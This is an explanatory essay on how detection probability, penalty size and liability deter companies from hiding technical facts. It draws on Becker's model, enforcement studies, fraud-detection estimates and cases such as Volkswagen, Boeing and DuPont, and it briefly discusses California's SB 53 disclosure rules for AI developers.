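# Deterring Companies from Hiding Technical Facts: Detection Odds, Penalty Size and Executive Liability

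## What corporate nondisclosure is, and the calculation behind deterrence

Corporate nondisclosure, or concealment, means knowingly withholding or misstating a technical fact that a company has a duty to tell a regulator, a customer or its own board. It differs from keeping a lawful secret, such as a recipe or production process, which the company has no duty to disclose. It also differs from honest ignorance, in which the company has not discovered the fact or has reasonable grounds for believing something else.

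California's SB 53, a 2025 law on companies that train the most capable AI models, shows how legislators can separate lawful from unlawful nondisclosure. Developers may redact the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. The law bans misleading statements but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. A company can also owe a fact to one recipient and lawfully keep it from another. For example, developers must give a state office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, and those summaries stay confidential, the California Legislature's bill analysis notes.

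A company that suspects a hazard but chooses not to test for it has no result to withhold. Unless it had a duty to run the test, it has not concealed anything in the sense used here, though the harm may be just as great. A rule that punishes only the withholding of known facts therefore gives companies some reason to avoid learning them.

The main cases are Volkswagen, Boeing and DuPont. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognized a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution to the legal level only during the test. In 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about a flight-control system on that model. DuPont released PFOA, a toxic and very persistent chemical used to make Teflon, from its West Virginia plant for six decades without telling the authorities or the neighbours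 what it knew about the hazard. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs this history from the company's internal documents.

### Who runs the tests

An inspector can count a factory's fire exits, but finding out what a chemical does to the human liver over twenty years, or what a car's engine software does on the motorway, requires testing. The company usually does the testing because it owns the product, employs the specialists and needs the results for its own purposes, so the regulator mostly sees what the company submits.

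Since the Toxic Substances Control Act took effect in 1976, American regulation of chemicals already in use has relied on companies to report damaging information about their own products, Shapira and Zingales explain. In their view, this gave the maker of a very profitable chemical a reason to suppress what it knew and to avoid paying for more research. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered companies a limited amnesty for late reports of chemical risks and received some 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies may have filed some of them out of caution, about risks too slight to need reporting, so the total is not a count of concealed risks. But it does suggest that the agency had been seeing only a small part of what the industry knew.

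More recent rules still depend heavily on the company's own account. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes how SB 53 requires large AI developers to send a state agency any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. The agency receives the developer's assessment, which is not the same as testing the model.

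Victims are often no better placed. In their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) observed that private lawsuits work well when victims know who injured them. A customer whose supplier breaks a contract knows whom to sue, but people who breathe exhaust fumes or drink contaminated water may not know that anyone has injured them. Polinsky and Shavell see a case for public enforcement against harms of this kind. However, a public enforcer that relies on the company's figures may not know about the harm either.

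New products make the problem worse. In *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, a review of two decades of research on enforcement, the political scientist Scholz (1997) pointed out that companies generally discover an innovation's economic potential long before anyone knows its social harms. Knowledge of the harms benefits everybody, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. One remedy is to require approval before sale, as with prescription drugs, so that a company has to find out about a product's harms before it can profit from it.

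### Becker's calculation

In the standard economic account, a company that holds a damaging fact decides whether to disclose it by weighing the likelihood and size of a penalty for hiding it against the money it would lose by disclosing it. The economist Gary Becker set out this account in 1968. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), he traced it to a day when he was late to examine a student and had to choose between a car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the likelihood of a ticket and the size of the fine against the price of the car park, and parked on the street. It then occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation when it decided how often to inspect and how much to fine.

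Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of the 1968 article, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility from it exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. The expected utility of the offence is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment, p the probability of conviction, and U the function that turns money into satisfaction. The offender receives Y either way and pays f only on conviction.

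Suppose now that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, meaning that a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million weighs exactly as much as a certain loss of $1 million. U then drops out and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. For a company deciding whether to hide a technical fact, let G be the gain from concealment, that is, what the company earns or saves compared with disclosing. Let p be the detection probability, the chance as the decision-maker sees it that someone finds the concealment out and punishes it, and let F be the penalty. The company conceals when

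G > pF

Suppose a company stands to gain $100 million by concealing a fact and sees a 10% chance of detection. If the penalty is $500 million, the expected penalty is only $50 million, so concealment leaves the company $50 million ahead on average. Disclosure is more profitable only if the penalty exceeds $1 billion. Ten such companies would gain $1 billion in total and on average one would be caught, so the group comes out ahead if that one pays less than $1 billion.

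G can be money earned or money saved; Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that does not buy pollution-control equipment. F covers everything the company loses on detection, including fines, compensation, repairs and lost business. Shapira and Zingales separate legal from reputational losses and write a test of the same form, B > π(L + R), where B is the benefit, π the probability of detection, L legal damages and R lost future business.

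The probability in this calculation is the company's own belief about its chance of being caught, which can be wrong. Scholz reported from his own research on tax compliance that taxpayers' fear of detection bore no relationship to their objective risk. If a regulator doubles its inspections and nobody notices, the calculation doesn't change. A company that wrongly thinks it is being watched may behave well anyway.

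Shapira and Zingales defend treating companies as risk neutral, arguing that diversified shareholders care about the average outcome across the many firms they own. That seems reasonable for a large listed company facing a penalty it could absorb, but less so for one whose survival is at stake. Risk neutrality also implies that a 10% chance of losing $1 billion is equivalent to a 50% chance of losing $200 million. Both theory and evidence give reasons to doubt that real decision-makers treat the probability p and the penalty F as interchangeable.

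Scholz listed other assumptions scholars make when they apply the simple model to corporations: companies are fully informed and maximize their own advantage, laws define misconduct unambiguously, legal punishment is the main reason to comply, and enforcement agencies use their resources as well as possible. He still thought the model was powerful where these assumptions hold, but had come to believe that they cover only a small part of the subject. Becker himself said in the lecture that conscience would keep many people from committing a profitable crime even with no danger of detection, though police and jails would be unnecessary if everyone felt that way. The inequality G > pF is best read as a test of whether the law gives a company that cares only about money a reason to disclose.

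### The break-even detection probability

Turning the inequality round gives a number that is often more useful than the expected penalty. The break-even detection probability is the value of p at which concealing and disclosing pay equally; below it, concealment pays. If the company keeps its gain even after detection, break-even comes where G = pF, so

break-even p = G / F

If the authorities take the gain away as well as imposing the penalty, the company enjoys G only when it escapes. Its expected profit is (1 − p)G − pF, and setting that to zero gives

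break-even p = G / (G + F)

where F now leaves out the money that merely returns the gain. For a gain of $100 million the two formulas give these results:

| Penalty F, not counting any return of the gain | Break-even p if the company keeps the gain | Break-even p if it must also give the gain back |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | none: concealment always pays | 100% |
| $100 million | 100% | 50% |
| $300 million | 33% | 25% |
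| $1 billion | 10% | 9.1% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 0.99% |

Taking back the gain matters a good deal when the penalty is about as large as the gain, but hardly at all when the penalty is many times larger. It is not enough by itself, because a company that risks only having to return what it made loses nothing by trying and will conceal unless detection is certain.

Which formula applies depends on the legal setting and on what F includes. G/F fits a fixed fine with no recovery of profits, as well as gains that no court is likely to measure, such as reaching the market a year before a rival. G/(G + F) fits cases in which a court orders disgorgement, the surrender of profits from an offence, on top of a fine. For example, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010) told judges sentencing an organization to add to the fine any gain that the organization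 had not paid and would not pay out as restitution or through other remedies. If F is already the total the company paid, including returned profits, then G/F is the right formula, and adding G again counts the same money twice and understates the break-even point.

Shapira and Zingales used the grand-total method for DuPont. They compared the roughly $19 million that the company saved by not installing equipment to destroy its PFOA emissions with the legal sanctions it eventually paid, worth about $100 million at 1984 values, and calculated a break-even probability of 19%. Including any reputational losses would lower that figure. The $19 million was also a gain from polluting, and concealment helped keep the polluting unpunished, so the gains from each are hard to separate. One way that hiding a technical fact differs from an ordinary offence is that it lowers its own probability of detection.

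### Deterrence, compensation and punishment

A payment of $1 billion after a scandal may serve several purposes, and an amount that serves one well can fail at another. Deterrence aims to discourage companies from hiding facts in the future. Compensation aims to restore the victims, as far as money can, to where they were before. Punishment aims to give the offender what it deserves.

Becker showed that if catching and convicting offenders cost nothing, the authorities could catch every offender, and a fine equal to the marginal harm would both compensate the rest of society exactly and deter the right number of offences. When some offenders escape, a fine equal to the harm deters too little. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and carries a 25% chance of a sanction. A $1,000 fine would compensate for the harm, but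 an offender deciding whether to act would expect to pay only $250. For the expected payment to equal the harm, the fine must be the harm divided by the probability of a sanction, which is $4,000.

Full compensation can fail to deter even when detection is certain. If a company gains $100 million by hiding a defect and then pays customers $60 million to cover their entire loss, it is still $40 million better off.

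The U.S. Sentencing Commission, in its chapter on organizations, directs courts to treat money spent on remedying harm as a means of making victims whole, not as punishment. But a dollar paid to a victim costs the company as much as a dollar paid to the Treasury, so compensation belongs in F.

Deterrence requires larger penalties for offences that are harder to detect, and the increase can be greater than seems deserved. A well-hidden offence is at least as blameworthy as a clumsy one, and most people would say somewhat more so, but hardly ten times more. Yet to deter a company with a $100 million gain and a 10% chance of detection, the loss if caught must exceed $1 billion, ten times the gain. If the chance of detection is 50%, the loss need only be a little over $200 million. A judge who thinks about desert will be uneasy about penalising the first company five times as heavily as the second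 for the same conduct.

### The company and the managers who decide

This calculation treats the company as one person who collects the gain G and pays the penalty F, but managers make the decisions and shareholders bear most of the cost. Shapira and Zingales thought it plausible that DuPont's 1984 board wanted to maximize shareholder value, because an incentive plan tied most directors' rewards to earnings and executives held about 1.5 million stock options. They also found that by the time news of PFOA surfaced, the decision-makers of the 1980s had died, had retired or were not mentioned in the press. A manager who shares in the gain and will be gone before the penalty arrives can favour concealment even when G is well below the company's expected penalty, pF. A manager who fears prison may disclose even when the company would profit from silence.

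## Detection probability: whether certainty deters more than severity

In the inequality G > pF, the detection probability p and the penalty F appear only as a product, so the same percentage increase in either deters a risk-neutral company equally. If the company sees a 5% chance of losing $1 billion, doubling either the chance or the penalty raises the expected penalty from $50 million to $100 million. Whether certainty deters more than severity therefore depends on factors this simple case omits.

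### Becker's case for rare detection and very high fines

Becker then compares the costs of the two ways to raise the expected penalty. Catching more offenders means paying for more police, inspectors and court time. He put the social cost of a higher fine at about zero, apart from the expense of collection, because a fine moves money from the offender to everybody else. If fines have no upper limit, a government can halve its inspections and double its fines, saving money while keeping the expected penalty the same. It can repeat this indefinitely, so the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and impose enormous fines on the few it catches.

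The economist Kolm summed up Becker's conclusion in 1973 as hanging offenders with probability zero, as Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011) note in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*. Governments seldom do anything like this. In *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment‐Proof Firms*, Davidson, Martin and Wilson (2012) report that over 200 articles on the economics of enforcement had appeared since 1968, many of them attempts to avoid Becker's conclusion. Polinsky and Shavell thought that existing practice was mistaken, and that governments could save a good deal by raising fines and cutting enforcement effort.

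The argument is logically valid, but its premises are doubtful. It assumes that offenders respond only to the expected fine pF, that fines can rise without limit, and that raising the fine F does not change the probability of detection p.

### When detection counts for more

When a court takes back the gain and adds a fine, doubling the chance of detection deters more than doubling the fine. Suppose concealment earns $100 million, the fine is $100 million and the chance of detection is 25%. A company that is caught loses $200 million, including the gain it hands back, so its expected loss is $50 million and concealment is profitable. Doubling the chance of detection to 50% raises the expected loss to $100 million, which equals the gain. Doubling the fine creates a 25% chance of losing $300 million, an expected loss of $75 million, so concealment is still profitable. A higher fine doesn't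 increase the profits the company surrenders or any compensation tied to the harm, while a higher chance of detection increases the expected loss from all of them.

Becker himself worked out what happens when offenders are not risk-neutral. In his expression for expected utility, raising p by a small percentage costs the offender an amount proportional to p[U(Y) − U(Y − f)], and raising f by the same percentage costs an amount proportional to p × f × U′(Y − f), where U′ is the satisfaction from one more dollar. Dividing both by pf shows that probability deters more when

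[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

Certainty deters more than severity when the average value of a dollar across the money the fine takes away is greater than the value of a dollar to an offender who has already paid. This is true for someone who likes risk, because he values an extra dollar more the richer he is. For someone who dislikes risk, severity deters more.

The table applies this to an offence that brings in $100 million and carries a 20% chance of a $50 million fine. Each row uses a different U, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. A lower number means the offence is less attractive.

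| Attitude to risk (U) | Starting point | Chance doubled to 40% | Fine doubled to $100 million | Stronger deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse (square root of income) | 9.41 | 8.83 | 8.00 | Severity |
| Neutral (income itself) | 90 | 80 | 80 | Equal |
| Seeking (income squared) | 8,500 | 7,000 | 8,000 | Certainty |

People with experience of the courts commonly believed that certainty deters more than severity. Becker noted that estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich for seven serious crimes, based on data from American states, usually supported this view. He inferred that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they faced. That inference holds only if expected-utility theory is right and the penalty f covers everything the offender loses. As the example of the returned gain shows, a risk-neutral offender can also respond more to the probability p than to f. The seven crimes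 also ranged from murder to car theft, and none was a company's decision.

A large company with diversified shareholders has little reason to prefer risk, but its managers may act as if they do because of how it pays them. A stock option, the right to buy shares at a set price, becomes worthless once the market price falls below that level. If a $2 billion penalty would already wipe out the value of a manager's options, a $4 billion penalty would cost the manager nothing more, but a higher chance of detection would still make the loss more likely.

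Whatever a company's attitude to risk, a cap on the penalty limits how far a larger penalty can make up for weak detection. The cap can come from statute or from the company's ability to pay. If concealment gains a company $100 million and the maximum penalty is $400 million, concealment is profitable on average until the chance of detection reaches 25%. Below that, only better detection can remove the incentive to conceal.

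Fines large enough to bankrupt a company also have side effects. In Davidson and colleagues' model, firms borrow capital and then either obey a regulation or secretly ignore it, and the government collects its fine before lenders are repaid. A firm that would go bankrupt if caught knows it would not have to repay all its debt in that case. At an interest rate of 10% and a 20% chance of inspection, an extra dollar of capital therefore costs it 8 cents a year instead of 10. It borrows too much, and because lenders cannot tell it from honest firms, they charge the whole industry more.

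Davidson and colleagues concluded that moderate fines with frequent inspection are better when inspection is cheap, and that Becker's severe fines are better when it is expensive. Hidden technical facts are often among the most expensive things to inspect for, which weakens the case for relying on detection alone.

Becker's policy also works only if people take very small probabilities seriously. Suppose concealment earns $10 million and carries a one-in-200 chance of a $3 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $15 million, so a company that calculates it would disclose. A manager who treats a one-in-200 chance as zero would conceal even if the penalty were $30 billion, and could be deterred only by a higher probability of punishment.

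People who misjudge probabilities still take them into account, and Becker's conclusion can hold for them. Dhami and al-Nowaihi noted that decades of experiments contradict expected-utility theory, and tested the conclusion under two alternatives in which people give probabilities more or less weight than the true odds deserve. In one of them, cumulative prospect theory, people also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more keenly than gains. Becker's conclusion held under both. Their model allows punishments to rise without limit, which a company's penalties cannot do, but it shows that ordinary misjudgement of risk is not enough to justify favouring certainty over severity.

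Courts can also weaken the deterrent effect of a severe penalty by imposing it less often. Becker suggested that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if punishments are very high, and noted that English law once prescribed death for many lesser offences but the authorities rarely carried it out. Suppose a legislature doubles a fine from $500 million to $1 billion, and courts become more cautious, so the chance of a company paying it falls from 20% to 12%. The expected penalty rises from $100 million to $120 million instead of doubling to $200 million. If the chance falls below 10%, the new fine deters less than the old one did.

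In technical cases, a company can often argue that its engineers had not understood the fact, and a court that doubts its guilt will hesitate to impose a ruinous fine. Dhami and al-Nowaihi list objections to Becker's policy, including the losses that large fines cause innocent people and the temptation for enforcers to collude with offenders who have a great deal to lose.

### When severity counts for more

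A small chance of a ruinous penalty deters a risk-averse decision-maker more than a larger chance of a moderate one, if the average loss is the same. A company whose survival is at stake may be risk-averse, as may a manager whose wealth and career depend on one employer. Becker saw that risk aversion strengthens his case for rare detection, because making detection rarer and penalties harsher then reduces crime as well as saving money.

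In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) reports laboratory experiments on compliance in which increasing the severity of punishment deterred more than an equivalent increase in its probability. Research using crime statistics has usually found the opposite. However, experimenters can set the odds of punishment exactly, whereas a company that hides a fact has to guess them.

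In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (2012), Earnhart and Friesen gave hypothetical scenarios to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act. They found that facilities were equally sensitive to the size of a fine and its likelihood, as a risk-neutral company would be, and that corporate culture was an important influence on compliance. Because the managers only said what they would do, they may in practice be more or less willing to disregard a small fine than they admit to an interviewer.

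### Evidence from chemical plants

How companies actually behave is harder to establish. In *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*, Yeager (2016) judged that companies are less sensitive to the usual legal threats than the classic deterrence model suggests, and noted how little scientific knowledge there is about deterring them.

Earnhart and Friesen's working paper *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2014) directly compares the two deterrents, using data on 508 large American chemical plants from 1995 to 2001. Each plant had a permit limiting its wastewater discharges and had to report them, generally every month. The outcome was the discharge of suspended solids as a share of the permitted amount. Dropping plants and months without usable data left 23,193 monthly observations from 406 plants. The average plant discharged about 32% of its limit, so much of the variation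 was among plants that were already complying.

They measured certainty by the number of federal sanctions per month of operation over the previous twelve months, and severity by the average cost of a sanction. They counted sanctions against the plant separately from those against other large chemical plants in the same state. They also let the effect of certainty depend on severity, and vice versa. The table gives the estimated change in a plant's discharge ratio when certainty or severity rises by 1%.

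| Lever | Other lever at its lowest | Other lever at its highest |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent sanctions on the plant itself | no clear effect | 0.40% less pollution |
| Larger sanctions on the plant itself | 0.11% more pollution | 0.05% less pollution |
| More frequent sanctions on other plants | 0.18% more pollution | 0.13% less pollution |
| Larger sanctions on other plants | no clear effect | 0.06% less pollution |

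Certainty deterred more than severity where punishment was both likely and severe. Where enforcement was weak, raising only one of the two either had no useful effect or coincided with more pollution. The journal version, Earnhart and Friesen's *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2023), reports the same pattern.

Strong enforcement was rare, though. For sanctions on other plants, severity had a significantly better effect than certainty in about 73% of the monthly observations, and certainty had the better effect in only about 8%. In most of the 73%, larger sanctions made no clear difference and more frequent ones were associated with more pollution. Taken at face value, these figures count against issuing many small fines and support frequent detection only when a substantial penalty follows it.

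There are two proposed explanations for why the fines backfired. Many managers obey partly because they think they should, and a trivial fine can lead them to see breaking the rule as something they can simply pay for. A manager who sees a neighbour fined may also conclude that the danger has passed, or that the regulator has spent its budget. Both explanations are plausible, and the data cannot distinguish between them.

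Sanctions were also rare, which is a statistical reason for caution. At most about 3% of the observations can have followed a sanction against the plant itself, and Earnhart and Friesen had to replace all the zeros with a small positive number before taking logarithms. The estimates for weak enforcement therefore depend heavily on how the model treats plants that had no sanctions. When the economists used inspections to measure certainty, as earlier researchers had done, neither certainty nor severity had a detectable effect.

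The most important limitation for concealment is that the plants reported their own pollution figures. A plant that responded to tougher enforcement by falsifying its reports would look in these data like one that had cleaned up. Earnhart and Friesen thought such falsification unlikely to be common because employees can go to prison for it. They may well be right about suspended solids in wastewater, which an inspector can check with a sample, but their argument is less reassuring for facts that only the company knows how to measure.

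### How many corporate frauds come to light

Estimating p is difficult because nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) addresses this by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. Meanwhile, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were looking for the next Enron.

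The three economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. If extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the Andersen clients, and if those clients were no more dishonest than other companies, dividing the other companies' fraud rate by the Andersen clients' rate gives the normal chance of detection. For example, if 3% of Andersen clients and 1% of the others were found to have committed fraud, that chance is one in three.

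The estimated probability of detection varied with the kind of misconduct. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for accounts that companies had to correct for reasons other than clerical error, 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud, and 0.52 for enforcement releases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Pooling the auditor-exposed frauds with the corrected accounts, where the method works best, gave 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). Based on this figure, an estimated 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

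The assumption that Andersen's clients were ordinary companies holds up fairly well. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct before the collapse, they looked no worse than other companies. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups had similar rates of exposed fraud. The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is weaker, because in perhaps a quarter of cases the old Andersen partner moved to the new audit firm and took the client along. If scrutiny missed any fraud, the true chance of detection is lower than the estimated one third, which is better read as an upper limit.

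The odds of detecting technical concealment are probably well below this ceiling. Some shareholder lawsuits concern important facts that a company failed to disclose and that had nothing to do with its accounts. In an earlier set of lawsuits, 35% concerned silence about some other illegal act, such as the price-fixing arrangement between the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's. Dyck and colleagues accept that Andersen's fall was unlikely to expose all such cases. A new auditor will recheck a chemical company's revenue but has no reason to look for a toxicology study in a laboratory archive. The lawsuits also contained only allegations, and the companies settled before any court established intent.

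The figure also differs from the p on which a company acts. It is an average over companies that committed fraud, presumably including many that thought they were unlikely to be caught, and it leaves out those that considered the odds and stayed honest. It is still useful for order-of-magnitude estimates. For a company that keeps its gain even if caught, a one-in-three chance of detection makes the break-even penalty three times the gain. If the chance is 5% for a well-hidden technical fact, the break-even penalty is twenty times the gain.

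### How hidden facts come out

Whether a regulator can raise p depends on how the fact is likely to surface. Regulators have most control over inspections, but an inspection need not lead to a penalty. The chemical plants in Earnhart and Friesen's sample received about one and a half inspections a year on average, and a federal sanction only about once in forty years. Much of that gap exists because most plants were well within their limits, but it still makes the number of inspections a poor guide to p.

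If every inspection had an independent 10% chance of finding a hidden fact, annual inspections would have about a 65% chance of finding it within ten years. But inspections for technical facts are often not independent, because an inspector whose instruments or checklist cannot reveal the fact will miss it every year. More visits then add little, while one visit with the right test could reveal it. Surprise inspections also help, because a company that knows when and how inspectors will test can prepare. Volkswagen's software automated this preparation by recognizing the emissions test.

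Independent testing avoids this problem when outsiders measure the product under conditions the company did not choose, as researchers did when they tested diesel cars on the road. This requires access. Anyone can buy a car, but outsiders cannot get the results of a manufacturer's animal studies or a product that never leaves the building. The testers must also gain from finding problems. The auditors who replaced Andersen did, because they would have had to answer for anything they missed. An auditor who hopes to keep a client for another ten years has less reason to look.

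Nobody foresaw Andersen's collapse, as Dyck and colleagues stress, so it exposed existing frauds without having deterred anyone from starting them. A rule that forces every company to change its auditor or testing laboratory at fixed intervals might expose fewer frauds, because some companies would expect the change and decide not to commit fraud.

Insiders can reveal facts that no outsider would know to look for, and detection becomes more likely as more insiders know the secret. If 50 people know it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 39%. If five people know, it is about 5%. A company can therefore lower the probability of detection by telling fewer employees, though this is hard when engineers need the information for their work.

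A reward gives employees a financial reason to report what their company is hiding. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in future earnings by reporting and thinks there is a 5% chance that a report will lead to a penalty. Without a reward, the engineer's only reason to report is conscience. If the law pays 10% of the penalty and the penalty would be $500 million, the expected reward is $2.5 million, which is more than the engineer would lose. Doubling the penalty doubles the reward, so colleagues with more to lose would also have a financial reason to report. Under such a rule, a more severe penalty also makes detection more certain, so it matters much less which of the two deters more.

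Rewards also attract weak or false reports that investigators must sift through, and an insider whose payment grows with the penalty may wait to report while the harm gets worse. None of the estimates above measures how large these effects are.

Journalists, short sellers and shareholders' lawyers look for facts that they can publish, trade on or sue over. They usually start from a visible sign, such as a leaked document or a sharp fall in the share price, so they tend to amplify an earlier disclosure. They also look harder at cases where more money is at stake. When Dyck and colleagues repeated their analysis on companies with less than $750 million in assets, the estimated chance of detection for securities fraud fell from 0.47 to 0.29. They attributed the drop to lawyers having less to gain from suing small companies. A small supplier with a dangerous secret may therefore be safer from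 exposure than the large manufacturer that buys its parts.

Accidents expose concealment without anyone having to look for it, and how soon they happen depends on the hazard and on sales. A defect that brings down one flight in a million will cause an accident every three years or so on average in a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day, but only about every 55 years in a fleet that makes 50. A company that sells a defective product widely therefore raises both its gain and its chance of detection, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Toxic exposure such as DuPont's produces no comparable signal, because the illnesses appear years later and have other possible causes. For such harm, a regulator that waits for an accident may wait indefinitely, so the probability of detection depends on insiders and independent tests.

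## Penalty size: how large a fine must be, and what limits it

If a hidden fact is likely to come out only through an insider or an independent test, the chance of detection is low and the penalty has to be many times the gain. The right size depends on whether the fine is meant to make the company pay for the harm or to make concealment unprofitable.

### Fines based on harm and fines based on gain

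Polinsky and Shavell set the fine at the harm divided by p, which leaves a company free to cause harm when its gain exceeds that harm. In their example, a firm can discharge a pollutant or pay to haul it to a disposal site. If hauling would cost more than the harm, society is better off with the discharge, and the fine does not prevent it.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, recommended that even companies that had met all their duties to prevent and report employees' wrongdoing should still owe a fine equal to the harm divided by p. Otherwise, a company that took reasonable care would not bear the full cost of its activities and would do too much of them.

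A legislator who only wants to make concealment unprofitable would divide the company's gain, rather than the harm, by p. Suppose a company saves $20 million by hiding a defect that does $500 million of harm, and the chance of detection is 10%. The gain-based fine is $200 million and the harm-based fine is $5 billion, 25 times as much. If the company instead gained $500 million by hiding a flaw that did $20 million of harm, the harm-based fine would be only $200 million. Its expected cost would be $20 million, so the company would hide the flaw.

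Whether that outcome is acceptable depends on whether the company's gain counts as a benefit to society. Polinsky and Shavell count it, but note that some writers disagree, and that leaving it out would call for stronger and possibly complete deterrence. There is a good reason to leave it out in cases of concealment, because a company that thinks its product is worth the risk can disclose the fact and let the regulator or the customer decide. The minimum fine for deterring concealment is therefore the gain divided by p. When the harm is larger than the gain, a fine based on harm leaves a margin for error in estimating the gain and p.

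Courts have trouble measuring the gain, the harm and p. The company knows its gain better than anyone else, and the harm from a toxic chemical may take decades to appear.

### The ability-to-pay limit

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. Limited liability protects its shareholders' other assets, so once a fine equals the company's value, W, a larger one adds nothing. Since a fine deters only gains up to pF, and F cannot exceed W, the largest gain that any fine can deter is

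G = pW

At a 10% chance of detection, no fine deters a gain above a tenth of the company's value. For a company worth $50 billion, the limits are:

| Chance of detection | Largest gain that any fine can deter |
|---|---|
| 50% | $25 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion |
| 5% | $2.5 billion |
| 1% | $500 million |

This assumes the company has already paid its gain out to shareholders. If the gain is still in the company, the authorities can take it too, and the limit rises to pW/(1 − p). At a 10% chance of detection, the limit is a ninth of the company's value instead of a tenth.

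No fine on a company can make it disclose a fact that would destroy it. Suppose a company worth $2 billion sells a single product, and disclosure would make both worthless. Even if concealment had a 90% chance of being detected, and detection would ruin the company, concealing would leave shareholders with $200 million on average, while disclosing would leave them with nothing.

In *No Soul to Damn* (1981), the law professor John Coffee imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million by committing a crime. If the risk of being caught is 8%, the fine must be $12.5 million to deter the crime, which is more than the company can pay. Coffee called this problem the "deterrence trap".

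He thought that low detection rates were typical of corporate crime, and that economists had missed this because they mostly studied price-fixing. A price-fixing conspiracy needs several companies, so many people know about it. One alleged conspiracy of the 1970s involved at least 36 makers of forest products. A safety or environmental violation can stay inside one firm, whose employees can tell themselves they are making a technical judgement. Prosecutors may also struggle to prove intent.

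Coffee cited an estimate that the drug company Richardson-Merrell took in an extra $7 million by suppressing adverse findings about its drug MER/29, which delayed the drug's withdrawal by two years. He predicted cases in which a company would gain $10 million or more and face a less than 10% risk of being caught, so the penalty would have to be at least $100 million. He thought few companies, if any, could pay that.

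Large companies can now pay far more. Volkswagen set aside €16.4 billion in its 2015 accounts for the costs of its emissions scandal, the law professor John Armour reported in *Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal*, on the University of Oxford's law blog. For a company of that size, the trap matters mainly when the gain is a large fraction of the company's value.

It matters sooner for a young company whose value consists mostly of future profits. Coffee noted that such a company may have a high share price but little cash, few assets and little ability to borrow. Lenders are also reluctant to finance a newly convicted company's penalty. The largest cash fine the company can pay may therefore be far below W.

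### Legal ceilings

The law often caps fines well below what a company could pay. US federal criminal law allows a fine of up to twice the gain from an offence or twice the loss it caused to others, whichever is greater, though judges may set this rule aside if working out the figures would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. If the gain is larger than the loss, the maximum fine is twice the gain, and concealment is profitable when the chance of detection is below 50%, assuming the company loses nothing else. If the company must also return the gain, concealment is profitable only when the chance is below a third. The cap is far less restrictive when the loss is much larger than the gain. For the company that saved $20 million by hiding a defect that did $500 million of harm, the maximum fine is $1 billion, which is enough to deter concealment if the chance of detection is above 2%.

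The European Union usually caps fines at a percentage of a company's turnover. Under its competition law, the cap is 10% of total turnover in the previous business year. Under its data protection law, the cap for the most serious breaches is 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Act also uses percentages.

Turnover is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a company gained by hiding a fact. A company with $20 billion of turnover faces a maximum competition fine of $2 billion. At a 10% chance of detection, that fine deters gains of up to $200 million, or 1% of one year's sales, though concealment can last many years. A company with $100 million of turnover faces a maximum of $10 million, even if investors value it at billions. Compensation, repairs and penalties in other countries can bring the total above any of these ceilings.

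### Who pays a corporate fine

The cost of a company's fine falls on other people, and in 1981 Coffee described four groups that bear it. Shareholders lose first, as their shares fall in value, though some of those who profited from the offence may already have sold. Bondholders and other creditors are owed money by a riskier company. If the fine threatens the company's solvency, managers may lay off workers who gained nothing from the offence. A company with little competition may raise its prices, so that the people the law was meant to protect pay for the fine.

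Economists can reply that a fine for past conduct does not change which activities are profitable. A factory that made money before the fine still makes money afterwards, and a company that could increase its profits by raising prices should already have done so. Coffee answered that companies often keep marginal operations going until a financial crisis forces them to cut costs, and that a fined company may be unable to borrow to fund its profitable operations. The risk to workers therefore depends on whether the fine leaves the company short of cash.

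The evidence on whether fines cause job losses is indirect. Atkinson (2024), in *Mandatory Equity Issuances as a First-Best Solution to Punishing Corporate Misconduct*, found no systematic empirical evidence linking the two, but cited considerable research showing that companies cut jobs after bankruptcies and loan defaults.

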